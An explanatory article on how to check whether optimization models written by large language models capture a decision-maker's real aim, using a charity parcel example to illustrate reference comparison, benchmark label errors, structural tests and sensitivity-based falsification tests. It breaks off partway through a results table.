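# Checking whether an AI-built decision model captures what the decision-maker wants

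## What a decision model is and where it can depart from the decision-maker's aim

A decision model is a mathematical description of what someone can decide, what limits the decision has to respect, and what counts as a better outcome. A computer can use it to work out a recommended decision. Specialists in operations research, the discipline that applies mathematics to decisions, have traditionally written these models by hand. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them from a description in ordinary words.

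A model of this kind can run without error and give an answer that is mathematically guaranteed to be the best possible within the model, even if the model does not capture what the decision-maker wanted. An expert who spends weeks discussing the problem with a client has many chances to notice the mismatch. A manager who types a paragraph into a chatbot and gets a plan a minute later has fewer, and may not be able to read the model.

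### The parts of a model

Suppose a charity has 100 hours a week to deliver parcels. Each parcel takes 1 hour to deliver in town and 2 hours in a village. Households in town want at most 80 parcels a week, and households in the villages want at most 40. The manager wants to deliver as many parcels as possible.

The manager can choose two quantities, the number of town parcels (t) and the number of village parcels (v). These are the decision variables. The constraints are the limits on them: the hours, and the number of parcels that people want. The objective function is the quantity to maximize, here the total number of parcels. The fixed numbers (100, 1, 2, 80 and 40) are the parameters, which the model takes as given. Put together, they make an optimization model:

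- maximize t + v
- subject to t + 2v ≤ 100
- with t between 0 and 80, v between 0 and 40, both whole numbers

A town parcel takes one hour to deliver and a village parcel takes two, so town parcels come first. Eighty town parcels take 80 hours, and the remaining 20 hours are enough for 10 village parcels, which makes 90 in all.

No other mix can beat 90 parcels. Adding the hours limit (t + 2v ≤ 100) to the limit on town parcels (t ≤ 80) gives 2t + 2v ≤ 180, or t + v ≤ 90. Every plan that satisfies the constraints also satisfies this inequality, so 90 is the optimal value.

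A solver is a program that does the same job for models far too large for pencil and paper. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* that once a "complete" solver finishes its search, the best solution it has found is certain to be optimal. Like the two-line proof above, this guarantee covers the plans that the constraints allow, ranked by the objective function.

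The objective function also differs from the manager's aim. The manager wants what the parcel count stands for, such as fewer households going short, but the model contains only the count.

### From a description to a recommended decision

In the usual arrangement, an LLM turns the problem description into a formulation (the variables, constraints and objective in mathematical form) and then turns the formulation into code. A solver runs the code, and any error message goes back to the LLM, which tries again. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, trace this arrangement to OptiMUS, a 2024 system.

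*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits the LLM's part of the work into four stages that imitate an expert: understand, formalize, synthesize and verify. For the charity, the LLM would first list what the description contains: two quantities to choose, an hours limit, two limits on demand and a goal. It would then write the formulas and decide what type of number each variable is. *ReLoop* has the LLM consider whether anyone can order 2.7 pallets, and the charity's parcels must likewise be whole numbers. Next, the LLM would write the code, keeping the numbers in a separate data table so that they can be changed without touching the formulas. Last, it would check the code against the original description for anything it had left out.

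What the solver receives can be very short. ojAlgo's *Solve Optimisation Models from Your AI Assistant* (2026) describes a connector through which Claude, Codex and other assistants send a model to a solver as plain text. In that format the charity's problem looks like this:

```
Maximize
 parcels: town + village
Subject To
 hours: town + 2 village <= 100
Bounds
 0 <= town <= 80
 0 <= village <= 40
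General
 town village
End
```

The reply would contain the status OPTIMAL, the objective value 90, and the values 80 and 10 for the two variables. The assistant would then turn this back into a sentence that gives the manager a delivery plan.

Commercial products add steps to this core. Gurobi (2026), a solver maker, made its assistant Modeler generally available in October 2026. According to the company's manual, Modeler asks the user clarifying questions one at a time and writes a specification in business language, covering the objective, constraints, data, test scenarios and what is out of scope. It then generates the code and one test per scenario from the specification, runs the tests, and revises the code until they all pass or it finds a contradiction that the user has to settle. In its terms of service, Gurobi still tells users to verify any output independently before relying on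 it.

People bring the field's traditional problems to such tools. In *Decisionhouse*, Brucato, Kholodkov and colleagues (2026) list supply-chain routing, shift scheduling and portfolio selection among them, and judge that producing the formulation is still the hard part. Such tools are attractive because this step takes experts anywhere from a day to several weeks, according to Microsoft's announcement of *OptiMind*, a small LLM trained to write formulations.

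Commercial users of optimization were slow at first to combine it with generative AI. In a survey of these users that Gurobi (2025) published in September 2025, a year before Modeler's general release, 6% of respondents combined the two, another 24% were experimenting, and 30% were interested but had not started.

Many of the systems in use do not build a model from scratch. Microsoft has used its OptiGuide system in production to answer "what if" questions from its cloud supply chain planners, and Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) observe in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* that most current agents still rely on existing models. In their own experiment, they described six industrial scheduling problems in words to three general-purpose LLMs and asked for complete models. The LLMs could largely formulate the problems, but the code was the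 main obstacle. When asked directly, they produced a script that ran correctly in 14.8% of cases, and a team of cooperating LLM agents raised this to 59.3%.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A translation error is a mismatch between the written description and the model. Suppose the LLM leaves the limit on delivery hours out of the charity's model. Only the limits on demand remain, so the solver returns 80 town parcels and 40 village parcels, 120 in all. Delivering them would take 160 hours, but the charity has only 100.

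LLMs make this mistake in practice. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large-scale optimization problems, lists omitted capacity constraints among the typical faults in LLM-written solver programs. The largest category of error was wrongly specified constraints for Claude Opus 4.6 (39.1%) and faulty programming for Claude Fable 5 (32.0%). The mistake can occur when the LLM translates words into formulas or when it translates formulas into code. *OptArgus* (2026), a system of LLM agents that audits optimization models, therefore treats errors in the code separately, such as a program that maximizes a cost the formulation minimizes.

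Translation errors can also make a model too strict, and these errors may be harder to notice. Suppose the LLM applies the 2 hours to every parcel, in town or out, so the model allows only 50 parcels. The drivers can carry out that plan without complaining about overtime, but 40 households that could have had a parcel get none.

A missing requirement is something the decision-maker cares about that the description leaves out. Suppose the manager wants at least 20 parcels to reach the villages every week but never wrote this down. The LLM translates the description perfectly, and the solver returns 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels. The manager would have preferred 20 village parcels, which take 40 hours, and 60 town parcels in the other 60 hours. That plan is worse by the model's measure because it delivers 80 parcels instead of 90.

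Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, think the hardest part in practice is often modelling the right problem, more than solving it. They illustrate this with two versions of a school principal who wants new start times for ten schools. One gives two objectives, weights the first twice as heavily as the second, and rules out 7:50 for one school. An LLM can translate that almost word for word. The other talks about keeping transport manageable and not shaking things up too much, and mentions that families and staff are worried about an earlier start. Translating a description in one go assumes that the text closely matches the intended model. When it doesn't, Drossman and colleagues argue, the method has no way to discover what the person wants. Some people could not supply the missing part even if they tried, because they discover a requirement only when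 they see a concrete plan that violates it.

A wrong assumption about the world is a number or relation in the model that does not hold where people carry out the decision. For example, village trips take 3 hours in winter, but the description gave 2. The LLM copied the description correctly, and the manager has no unspoken wishes. The plan of 80 town parcels and 10 village parcels now needs 110 hours. Drivers who begin with the villages will deliver 10 parcels there and 70 in town before the hours run out, for a total of 80. A model with the right number would have produced a plan for 86.

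These can occur together. If the manager wants 20 village parcels and the roads are icy, the best plan delivers 40 parcels in town and 20 in the villages, a total of 60 instead of the 90 in the solver's plan.

### Why "optimal" settles none of this

Lian and colleagues use the term silent failure for code that runs without error and returns a solution satisfying the model's constraints, although the model misses part of what the description specified. Their examples are an inventory model that omits shelf life, so its plan includes expired stock, and a routing model that omits time windows, so trucks arrive after customers have left. In both cases the solver reports an optimal solution to the wrong problem. Strictly, their definition covers only translation errors, because it takes the description as the standard. But the term fits the unspoken wish and the winter roads just as well, because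 they also result in a clean run and an "optimal" plan that the manager should not follow.

The solver can expose some errors. If the LLM had read "at most 80" and "at most 40" as "at least", any plan would need at least 160 hours of work when only 100 are available, and the solver would report that no plan is feasible. If the LLM had dropped all three limits, the solver would report that the number of parcels could grow indefinitely. When only the hours limit is missing, the solver reports neither problem.

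A solver receives a set of permitted plans and a formula for ranking them, and "optimal" means that no other permitted plan ranks higher under that formula. The solver's input doesn't show whether the charity can carry out the permitted plans or whether the manager would rank them the same way. For example, the faulty model without the hours line has a proven optimum of 120, because t is at most 80 and v is at most 40, so t + v is at most 120. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), which examined solver programs written by LLMs, attributes essentially every wrong answer to the step from ordinary language to formal language, because the solvers it tested are sound.

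A wrong model can still return the right answer. In ojAlgo's demonstration, a workshop has 400 machine hours and can sell at most 100 chairs, which take 2 hours each, and 40 tables, which take 5 hours each. Making everything it can sell takes exactly 400 hours. Without the machine-hours limit, the solver still recommends 100 chairs and 40 tables, for the same profit. The error would show only in a week when a machine broke down and fewer than 400 hours were available.

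Feeding error messages back to the LLM helps only with failures that produce them. Peran and colleagues put pure coding errors, the type this loop can repair, at 21–31% of all failures. Training does not remove the rest. *PEARL* (2026), a study of LLMs that build models with a solver in the loop, found that training shifted the main type of failure from code that does not execute to code that executes but is mathematically wrong. That is progress, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes produce no error message, and the share of models that run can be much higher than the share that are correct.

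AI has become very good at solving decision models, but better solving does not make a model match the decision-maker's aim. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026), the strongest LLM matched or beat the best existing method on almost every problem tested in inventory control, queueing and product assortment. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave a single AI agent open problems from public collections, some of which had remained unsolved despite years of work on commercial solvers. The agent outperformed all human-designed software at finding and proving optimal solutions, typically in about half an hour. But Baek chose well-specified problems, and Rybin attached a file that already contained the objective and constraints. An agent with these abilities would solve the charity's model instantly whether or not it included the hours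 line.

### Verification and validation

People who check models professionally distinguish two kinds of check. *Quality assurance*, a guide for analysts in the British government, uses "verification" for checking that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, and "validation" for checking that it is fit for its purpose. The official guidance behind these terms is the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025). *Quality assuring analysis* explains that both checks apply to anything that takes an input, processes it and produces an output, even calculations on the back of a napkin, so they also apply to a ten-line model from a chatbot. The terms vary by field. Da Ros and colleagues call both activities validation, but they too separate checking the model against the real situation from checking the code against the model.

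Verification asks whether the LLM built the model as described, and translation errors are what it can find. A careful reader with the charity's description in one hand and the model in the other will see that the hours are missing. The same reader could compare the two documents all day without learning about the 20 village parcels, because neither document mentions them. Missing requirements and wrong assumptions about the world are matters for validation, which has to look outside the documents, to the manager and to the roads. (What it would take for a model to be valid is itself a matter of dispute.)

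A model that passes thorough-looking checks can easily be mistaken for one that captures what the decision-maker wants. The modeler's tests come from the specification, so if the village minimum was left out of it, the tests will not cover that minimum and a plan with 10 village parcels will pass them all. Routine data checks have a similar limit. *Analysis*, a chapter from a draft of the AQuA Book, recommends, among other things, testing data for internal consistency and screening them for outliers. The figure of two hours for a village trip is wrong in January, but it would pass both checks because it is consistent with everything else in the charity's records and looks ordinary.

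Researchers propose five main ways to detect a mismatch. The first is to compare the model with a reference model, which is a model of the same problem that experts accept as correct. The second is to change the data and test whether the model responds as it should. Both target translation errors, but the second needs no reference model. The third is to question the decision-maker, either before anyone writes the model or as drafts of the plan appear, which can reveal missing requirements. The fourth is to generate alternative plans, which can also reveal missing requirements, since a manager who sees a plan with 80 parcels next to one with 90 may realize that the smaller one is better. The fifth is to judge the model by the decisions it leads to, in simulation, against past choices or in actual use. This is the main defence against wrong assumptions about the world.

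## Comparing the model with a known correct one

Someone who already has a correct reference model of the charity's problem can determine whether the LLM's model matches it. A match is positive evidence that the LLM's model is right, at least as far as the reference model is. The other checks can reveal faults, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

Even researchers who want to do without references need them to measure their methods. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, designed a set of tests for models that have no reference. To find out how often the tests accuse a correct model, they needed 326 models that they could treat as correct. To find out how many faults the tests catch, they put known errors into those models, one at a time. (A model damaged on purpose in this way is a mutant.)

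Li and Hai's experiment also shows how much less a check can detect without a reference. In 270 of the mutants, they had deleted a constraint whose absence the tests could prove using the reference. The tests caught all 270 with the reference but none without it, because a deleted constraint leaves no trace in the model to test.

### Scoring by optimal value

Most researchers compare the two models by a single number, the optimal value. They take a problem whose optimal value someone has already worked out, which they call the label. They give the problem's description to an LLM, run the code it writes, and count the model as correct if the solver's optimal value matches the label within a small tolerance. *COMPASS* (November 2026), a system for building optimization models, still reports the share of models that pass this test, along with the share of programs that run.

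Comparing the optimal value makes sense because it is the same for all correct models of a problem, even if they use different names or list their constraints in a different order, and even if the problem has several equally good plans. For the charity, the label is 90.

A wrong model can also give the right value, like the workshop model that lacked its machine-hours limit. If the LLM leaves out the charity's limit of 40 village parcels, the solver still returns 90, because the best plan has only 10 village parcels. But if demand in town falls to 10 parcels a week, the correct model's plan has 10 town parcels and 40 village parcels. The faulty model's plan has 45 village parcels, which exceeds village demand by five.

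Li and Hai made 5,545 mutants using eight types of error, and 1,321 of them (23.8%) kept the correct optimal value. The share depended heavily on the type of error. Swapping "maximize" and "minimize" left the value unchanged in 1% of cases, while deleting a constraint did so in 42%.

Li and Hai chose the mix of errors behind the 23.8% themselves, so it doesn't measure the share of LLM mistakes that go undetected. They also tested models written by a small LLM, Qwen2.5-7B. It produced 562 models with the right value on problems from NL4OPT, a widely used collection of short word problems. The tests flagged 155 of these. Li and Hai checked those 155 and found real faults in 36. One kind of fault was a capacity written as a minimum, which didn't change the value because the best plan used exactly that amount. So at least 6% of the 562 models were wrong despite having the right value.

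Coincidental matches may be rarer with stronger LLMs. Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, compared models written by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 with reference models and found no strict false acceptances by value matching. But they had only 13 cases in which they could prove that the generated model and the reference permitted different plans, a small sample for finding such errors.

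### When the label is wrong

The opposite error is to fail a correct model because the answer key is wrong. NL4OPT contains a label and an expert's formulation for each problem, so the two can contradict each other. Li and Hai solved the formulations for 207 test problems, once allowing fractions and once requiring whole numbers. For 18 of the problems, neither answer matched the label.

Harder collections contain more errors. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), 11 experts searched the standard benchmarks for errors, and at least three experts had to confirm each error. All but one of the benchmarks had error rates above 15%. In IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, the rate was 54%. Microsoft, in its work on OptiMind, reports errors in 50% of IndustryOR's test problems and 41% of those in OptMATH, another benchmark.

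Some of these errors come from the problem descriptions rather than from slips in arithmetic. Some descriptions lack data, and others don't make clear whether quantities have to be whole numbers. If the charity had 101 hours, for example, the best total would be 90 whole parcels, or 90.5 if half parcels were allowed. If the label were 90.5, a model that sensibly allowed only whole parcels would be marked wrong.

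A wrong label can also lower a score by causing correct models to be marked wrong, so Peran and colleagues' conclusion that published scores are optimistic upper bounds seems too simple. The errors do undermine any fine comparison between systems.

Experts can repair the labels, but slowly. Microsoft's team of faculty and PhD students took a month and reviewed each benchmark four times. They also found five remaining problems in a version of IndustryOR that another group had already cleaned. Researchers do not always use the repaired versions. *Beyond Verified Answers* (September 2026) uses corrected versions of two benchmarks but the original OptMATH.

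### How far apart running and being right can be

With good labels, this method can show how many models run but are wrong. Lian and colleagues built RetailOpt-190 for this purpose in February 2026. It has 190 problems in which a retailer decides what to order and when. A typical problem has 10 to 30 constraints that affect one another. Short shelf lives, for instance, force a shop to order later, while long delivery times force it to order earlier. The researchers wrote the reference models by hand and used a solver to compute the labels.

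They tested five LLMs, three of them much smaller than the other two. These are the results when each LLM wrote its code in one go:

| LLM | Returns a feasible plan | Value within 0.01% of the label | Value within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% | 26.8% |
| OptMATH-Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

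DeepSeek's programs nearly always ran, but only one of the 190 was right. People quote the gap of about 90 percentage points between these two rates, but it applies to just one LLM. The three small LLMs rarely produced a feasible plan. When Lian and colleagues used ReLoop, Claude returned a feasible plan every time but was right only 31.1% of the time, so more than two-thirds of its models were silent failures.

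Stronger LLMs have come out since, but in June 2026 Peran and colleagues still listed 31.1% as the best result on this benchmark. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on a different set of 561 expert-reviewed tasks, each with reference models. GPT-5.5 reached an "optimal" status on 470 tasks and the correct value on 447. For Claude Opus 4.6 the numbers were 478 and 442.

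Claude Opus 4.6 has a gap of about 50 points on one benchmark and 6 on the other. The gap seems to depend at least as much on the problems as on the LLM, so a manager can't assume from a small gap on one set of problems that the gap will be small on another.

RetailOpt-190 also shows that a reference model reflects modeling choices. Its model charges no storage cost for goods that expire at the end of the period, while models built by LLMs often include one. Lian and colleagues count that as an error because it penalizes the same waste twice, but a shop owner who pays to store those goods might want the cost included.

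### Comparing the parts

Comparing the models piece by piece is more informative. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) calculate recall, the share of the reference's constraints that the LLM found, and precision, the share of the LLM's constraints that are in the reference. The charity's model without the village limit has perfect precision but a recall of two out of three, which reveals the error that the value of 90 hid.

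In one real case, an LLM had to assign aircraft. Its optimal value was exactly right, but it had found only two of the four constraints. It missed the aircraft's capacity and the rule that each assignment is a yes-or-no choice.

They do the same for the decision variables. To catch wrong numbers, they also put the same variable values into both models' formulas and measure how far the results differ. In their experiments on only four problems, finding all the constraints and getting their numbers right mattered most for the solver's answer.

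This kind of scoring depends on how someone divides a model into parts. An LLM can write one equation as two inequalities, which changes the count without changing the problem. In the aircraft case, Refai and Ahmed marked an extra constraint as an error although it only ruled out negative numbers.

### Comparing the structure

In *ORGEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted to judge the whole model without relying on one set of numbers. They tried repeating the value comparison with random data, but more than 60% of the models could not be evaluated because no plan was feasible. Among the rest, 5.89% of the pairs matched on some data but not on other data.

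They instead turn each model into a graph, a drawing of dots and lines. Each variable and each constraint gets a dot, and a line joins a variable to every constraint it appears in. The line is labelled with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. In the charity's graph, a line marked 1 joins the hours limit to town parcels, and a line marked 2 joins it to village parcels. A constraint's dot is labelled with its limit (here 100) and its direction (here "at most"), and a variable's dot with its weight in the objective and whether it must be a whole number.

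Two models have the same structure if relabelling and rearranging the dots turns one graph into the other. Trying every rearrangement would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues use a shortcut, the Weisfeiler-Lehman test:

1. Give each dot a colour according to the information it carries.
2. Recolour each dot according to its own colour, the colours of its neighbours and the numbers on the lines between them.
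3. Repeat until the colours no longer split any further.
4. Count the dots of each colour in both graphs.

Different counts show that the models differ, but different models can also have the same counts. For example, if six possible shop sites form a ring and no two neighbours may both open, at most three shops can open. If the sites instead form two separate rings of three, only one shop can open in each ring, so at most two can open in total. The test gives both graphs the same colours because in both versions every site has two neighbours and every rule concerns two sites.

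Wang and colleagues prove that the test is exact when both models are "symmetric decomposable". A model meets this condition if, after every dot with a unique colour is set aside, the remaining dots fall into groups with no lines between them, and each group contains the same colours, once each. Three identical vans, each with its own load limit, meet the condition if the only thing they share is one limit on total hours, because each van then forms a group with its load limit. The ring of shops fails because the rules tie all the identical sites together.

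All 394 reference models in the Bench4Opt benchmark meet the condition. An LLM's model that doesn't meet it can't be the same as the reference, so the method can always determine whether the two match. This takes about 32 seconds on average for problems that solvers had not yet solved. The best LLMs tested, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, matched the reference 54.82% of the time.

However, "exact" has a narrow meaning, because the proof concerns models that are identical except for names and order. If an LLM measured the charity's time in minutes, it would write 60t + 120v ≤ 6000. This permits the same plans, but the numbers on the lines are different, so the model fails the comparison. Wang and colleagues accept this strictness because they want the model to follow the description closely.

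Zhu and Xu's results suggest that the graph test can reject correct models. They proved that the LLM's model and the reference permitted the same plans in 233 pairs, but their version of the test rejected 51 of these. Some of the 51 may have had a wrong objective, but they proved that the objective also agreed in at least one case, so the 54.82% probably understates how many models were right.

### Proving that two models agree

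To accept every correct rewriting, a check has to compare which plans the two models permit and how they rank them. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that searches for counterexamples. A counterexample is either a plan that one model permits and the other forbids, or a pair of plans that the models rank differently. If the program proves that there are none, the models are equivalent for the given data. Otherwise, it returns one. For the charity's model without the village limit, it could return a plan with 41 village parcels and none in town, which takes only 82 hours but exceeds what the villages want.

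Zhang and colleagues use the method to compare an LLM's formulas with its own code. Across 3,034 problems and LLMs of six sizes, the formulas and code matched in 43.2% of cases before any repair. An expert who approves the formulas may therefore be approving a different model from the one the solver runs.

Such proofs are not always available. The program must first match each variable in one model to its counterpart in the other. *SOVER* (2026) has an LLM propose the pairs and adds a second pass because the LLM sometimes matches two variables to the same one. Zhu and Xu use fixed rules instead. Even after finding the pairs, they could determine whether the two models permitted the same plans in only 43% of cases, partly because the computation ran out of time. Their method and ORSMT are both limited to models with linear formulas.

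### Where the reference comes from

The charity's manager has no reference model, and if there were one, the manager could use it instead. Researchers who compare models with references accept this limit, so they mostly use the comparison to measure LLMs and checking methods before anyone relies on them. An exception is a company that wants to replace an old model it trusts with a faster version, because the old model can serve as the reference.

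If the charity pays an expert to write a reference from the same paragraph the LLM used, the reference will also lack the minimum of 20 village parcels and will also set a village trip in January at 2 hours. The two models would have the same value, constraints and graph, and a program could prove them equivalent.

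## Testing how the model responds when its data change

The charity's manager has no reference model, but can still change a number in the LLM's model, solve it again and see how the total number of parcels delivered changes. The total should never fall if the charity has more hours, or rise if village trips take longer. The manager can judge both responses without knowing that 90 is the correct total.

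Li and Hai compare this to how an experienced analyst examines a junior colleague's model. The analyst asks whether the plan improves when the budget doubles, or why one more truck makes it worse, rather than rebuilding the model. In their view, a description gives each number a role. "At most 80 parcels" makes 80 a limit, and "2 hours in a village" makes 2 the time one parcel uses up. Each role determines how the optimal value must change when the number does, so a model that responds differently must contain a fault.

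Lian and colleagues have another reason for using a solver to detect errors. An LLM that reviews its own model is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, while a solver computes what the model implies.

### Shadow prices and the value function

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's solution changes with its data. Analysts normally apply it to a model they already trust, for instance to find out what another driver would be worth. Its basic tool is the value function, which gives the optimal value for every possible value of a number in the model. For the charity's hours, some points on it are:

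| Hours available | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most parcels the charity can deliver | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Up to 80 hours, each extra hour allows one more delivery in town. After that, demand in town is met, so extra hours go to the villages, where each parcel takes two hours. Beyond 160 hours, all demand is met and extra hours add no deliveries.

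The gain from one more unit of a resource is called its shadow price. At 100 hours, the shadow price of an hour is half a parcel. (The charity can't deliver half a parcel, so in practice it needs two more hours to deliver one more.)

Faulty models have different value functions. Without the hours limit, the total is 120 in every column. If the LLM wrote "at least" instead of "at most" for the hours, the total is 120 in the columns up to 160 hours, but no plan is feasible at 200 hours because delivering everything takes only 160. An analyst could reject either model just by looking at these results.

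### Looking for any reaction at all

Lian and colleagues use this idea in ReLoop to look for constraints and objective terms that the LLM left out. If a limit is in the model, they reason, an extreme change to it should move the optimal value. The test has four steps:

1. An LLM reads the description and lists up to ten constraints that the model should contain, and up to ten costs or revenues that should be in the objective. It names the number that governs each one.
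2. The program changes one of these numbers drastically. It divides a capacity or a cost by 1,000, multiplies a demand or a revenue by 100, and divides anything else by 100.
3. The solver solves the changed model.
4. If the optimal value has moved by less than 5%, ReLoop flags the constraint or term as probably missing and has the LLM repair the model. It treats a change of 5% to 30% as uncertain and leaves the model alone. A larger change counts as evidence that the part is present. For a constraint, so does a result of "no feasible plan".

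In the charity's correct model, cutting the hours from 100 to 0.1 reduces the total from 90 to 0, so the hours limit passes. In the model without that limit, the total stays at 120 and ReLoop flags it. Cutting the limit on village parcels from 40 to 0.04 in the correct model rules out those parcels, and the total falls from 90 to 80. ReLoop counts this 11% change as uncertain.

ReLoop raised correctness from 22.6% to 31.1% on the retail problems of RetailOpt-190 with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest LLM that Lian and colleagues tested. The gain came from ReLoop's four-stage writing process, not from changing the data. When the researchers added ReLoop's components one at a time, the writing process alone brought correctness to 31.1%, and adding the tests did not change that figure. Most of the remaining faulty models were based on a wrong breakdown of the problem but were internally consistent,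 so they responded plausibly to changed data.

The tests did help on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 shorter problems. They raised Claude's correctness from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 of its models and spoiling 2, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 60.6% to 62.6%. Lian and colleagues say the tests work better on simpler problems because the LLM more often gets the overall structure right and omits a single constraint or cost, which the tests are designed to detect.

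ReLoop probably limits the benefit by discarding any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%, a safeguard against bad repairs. If the LLM restored the charity's missing hours limit, the total would fall from 120 to 90, a change of 25%. Under the published rules, ReLoop would then discard the repair and go back to the faulty model, even though it had detected the fault.

### Why a correct model may not react

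Suppose the description mentions that the charity's store holds 150,000 parcels, and the LLM correctly includes this limit. ReLoop shrinks it to 150. The charity still delivers 90 parcels, which is within the new limit, so ReLoop reports that the limit is probably missing.

This is common, because many organizations have more than enough of some resource. It occurs even in the basic scenario of RetailOpt-190, where each location has 99,999 hours of labour and selling a product takes none. If ReLoop tested the labour limit, it would flag the benchmark's own reference model.

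A different threshold would not solve the problem. Li and Hai prove that for any threshold above zero, one can build a correct model that the rule flags by making the store large enough. With a threshold of zero, the rule never flags anything. A model may fail to react either because a limit is missing or because the resource is abundant, and the size of the reaction can't show which.

Acting on false alarms can make results worse. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write eight models for each problem in MAMO EasyLP, another set of word problems. Choosing the most common optimal value gave the right answer for 43.6% of the problems. When they first discarded the models that the 5% rule flagged, this fell to 29.8%, because the rule had removed so many correct models. They used their own version of the rule without ReLoop's repair safeguards, so ReLoop as a whole may do better.

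Zhang and colleagues also tested ReLoop, but they judged it by whether an LLM's written formulas matched its code. ReLoop's data-changing tests gave a result for only 803 of 18,204 outputs. In 375 of those 803, the formulas and code didn't match, and the tests flagged 324 of them (86%). The tests also flagged 369 outputs whose formulas and code did match, which is at least 86% of the matching outputs with a result, since there were at most 428. Some of these flags may have been justified, because formulas and code can match each other while both contradict the description. But the flags were useless for telling whether the formulas and code matched.

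Such a test can miss a fault in a rule that contains no number to change. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a workshop makes boats, planes, trains and trucks from wood and steel. The LLM's formulas required at least as many planes as boats, but its code required at least as many boats as planes. ReLoop passed the code with full confidence. The best plan, 89 trains and nothing else, satisfies both versions of the rule, and the rule has no number that ReLoop could shrink.

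### Tests that every correct model passes

Li and Hai wanted tests that every correct model passes, which they call sound. They check for responses that the theory of optimization rules out, rather than whether the optimal value changes enough.

The simplest tests check that the total doesn't move in the wrong direction when a number changes. If the charity has 110 hours instead of 100, it can still carry out every plan that was possible before, so the best total can't fall. If it does fall, the model isn't treating the hours as an upper limit. Raising a required minimum or the time per parcel can only rule out plans, so the total can't rise. These tests work whether the store is nearly full or nearly empty, because a total that stays the same passes.

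Other tests check curvature, meaning how the shadow price changes. The charity uses its first hours where they achieve the most, so later hours can't be worth more than earlier ones. With 60, 100 and 140 hours, the totals are 60, 90 and 110. The middle total must be at least 85, the average of the other two. This test can fail if the LLM put a number in the wrong place, for example as a multiplier instead of a limit.

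The curvature tests must allow fractions of a parcel, even if the model requires whole ones. With whole parcels, 100, 101 and 102 hours give totals of 90, 90 and 91. The middle total is below 90.5, the average of the other two, so a correct model would fail the test.

Setting a resource to zero is a stricter version of what ReLoop does. Suppose the description includes a contract to deliver at least 20 parcels to the villages. With no hours, no plan can fulfil the contract, so a correct model must become infeasible. A model without the hours limit would still return a plan with 120 parcels. Li and Hai run this test only after a solver, using a structure they accept as correct, has proved that zero hours leaves no feasible plan. The test doesn't apply to the charity's actual problem, because delivering nothing is allowed there and zero hours still leaves a feasible plan.

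Another group of tests makes an activity so demanding that the plan should leave it out. If a village parcel took a million hours, the charity would deliver none, so the total should equal the total when village parcels are banned. In the correct model, both totals are 80.

Now suppose the LLM attached the two delivery times to the wrong places, so that town parcels take 2 hours and village parcels take 1. Raising the "village" time to a million then rules out town parcels and leaves 40 village parcels, but banning village parcels leaves 50 town parcels. The totals differ, so the model is wrong.

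For problems that minimize cost, the tests can set every requirement to zero. If the charity had to deliver at least 50 parcels as cheaply as possible, changing the 50 to 0 would make the cheapest plan to deliver nothing and spend nothing. If the model still reports a cost, it may contain a charge that no activity causes, or the LLM may have written the 50 permanently into the code. Li and Hai first confirm that doing nothing would be allowed and free.

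The last group swaps all the data of two comparable activities. Town parcels now take 2 hours with a demand of 40, and village parcels take 1 hour with a demand of 80. This is the same problem with the names exchanged, so the total must stay at 90. The swap is valid only if both activities have the same kinds of numbers in the same places. If the villages had a contractual minimum and the town did not, the total could legitimately change.

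Li and Hai add some tests that apply to any optimization model, whatever its numbers represent. For example, tripling every coefficient in the objective must triple the optimal value, and removing a constraint can't make the best plan worse. A well-built model of the wrong problem also passes these tests, but they are useful for finding software faults, such as a program that reports a different value from the one the solver found.

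### What a violation proves

Each of Li and Hai's tests rests on a proof that if the numbers play certain roles, the optimal value must respond in a certain way. When it doesn't, at least one number in the model plays a different role from the one stated, and the test identifies that number. A typical report would be that raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the optimal value from 3,540 to 3,890, which gives an analyst a place to start looking.

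The proof holds only if the stated roles are correct. If someone mislabels the 2 hours per village parcel as a limit, a correct model will fail the test, because raising the time per parcel reduces the total, while raising a limit should not. A pass means only that the model responded acceptably to the changes tested.

Li and Hai describe a bakery chain that has to choose which of three depots to open. Only one of the eight models that DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote was right. The sound tests passed it, while the 5% rule gave four warnings, the first about the capacity of a depot that the best plan left closed. The researchers then swapped one depot's capacity of 190 crates with a store's requirement of 110. The tests found that raising the supposed capacity made the problem infeasible and raising the supposed requirement made the plan cheaper, and these two impossible responses pointed to the swapped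 numbers.

### How many faults the tests find

For their main experiment, Li and Hai made 6,947 mutants from their 326 correct models, using eleven types of error. The sound tests flagged none of the correct models, while the 5% rule flagged 54.9% of them.

The table shows the detection rates. The first column of results is for tests whose required responses could be chosen using the known structure of the correct model, and the second is for tests where they could be chosen using only information from the model under test.

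| Error put into the model | Sound tests, with known structure | Sound tests, without it | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping "maximize" and "minimize" | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
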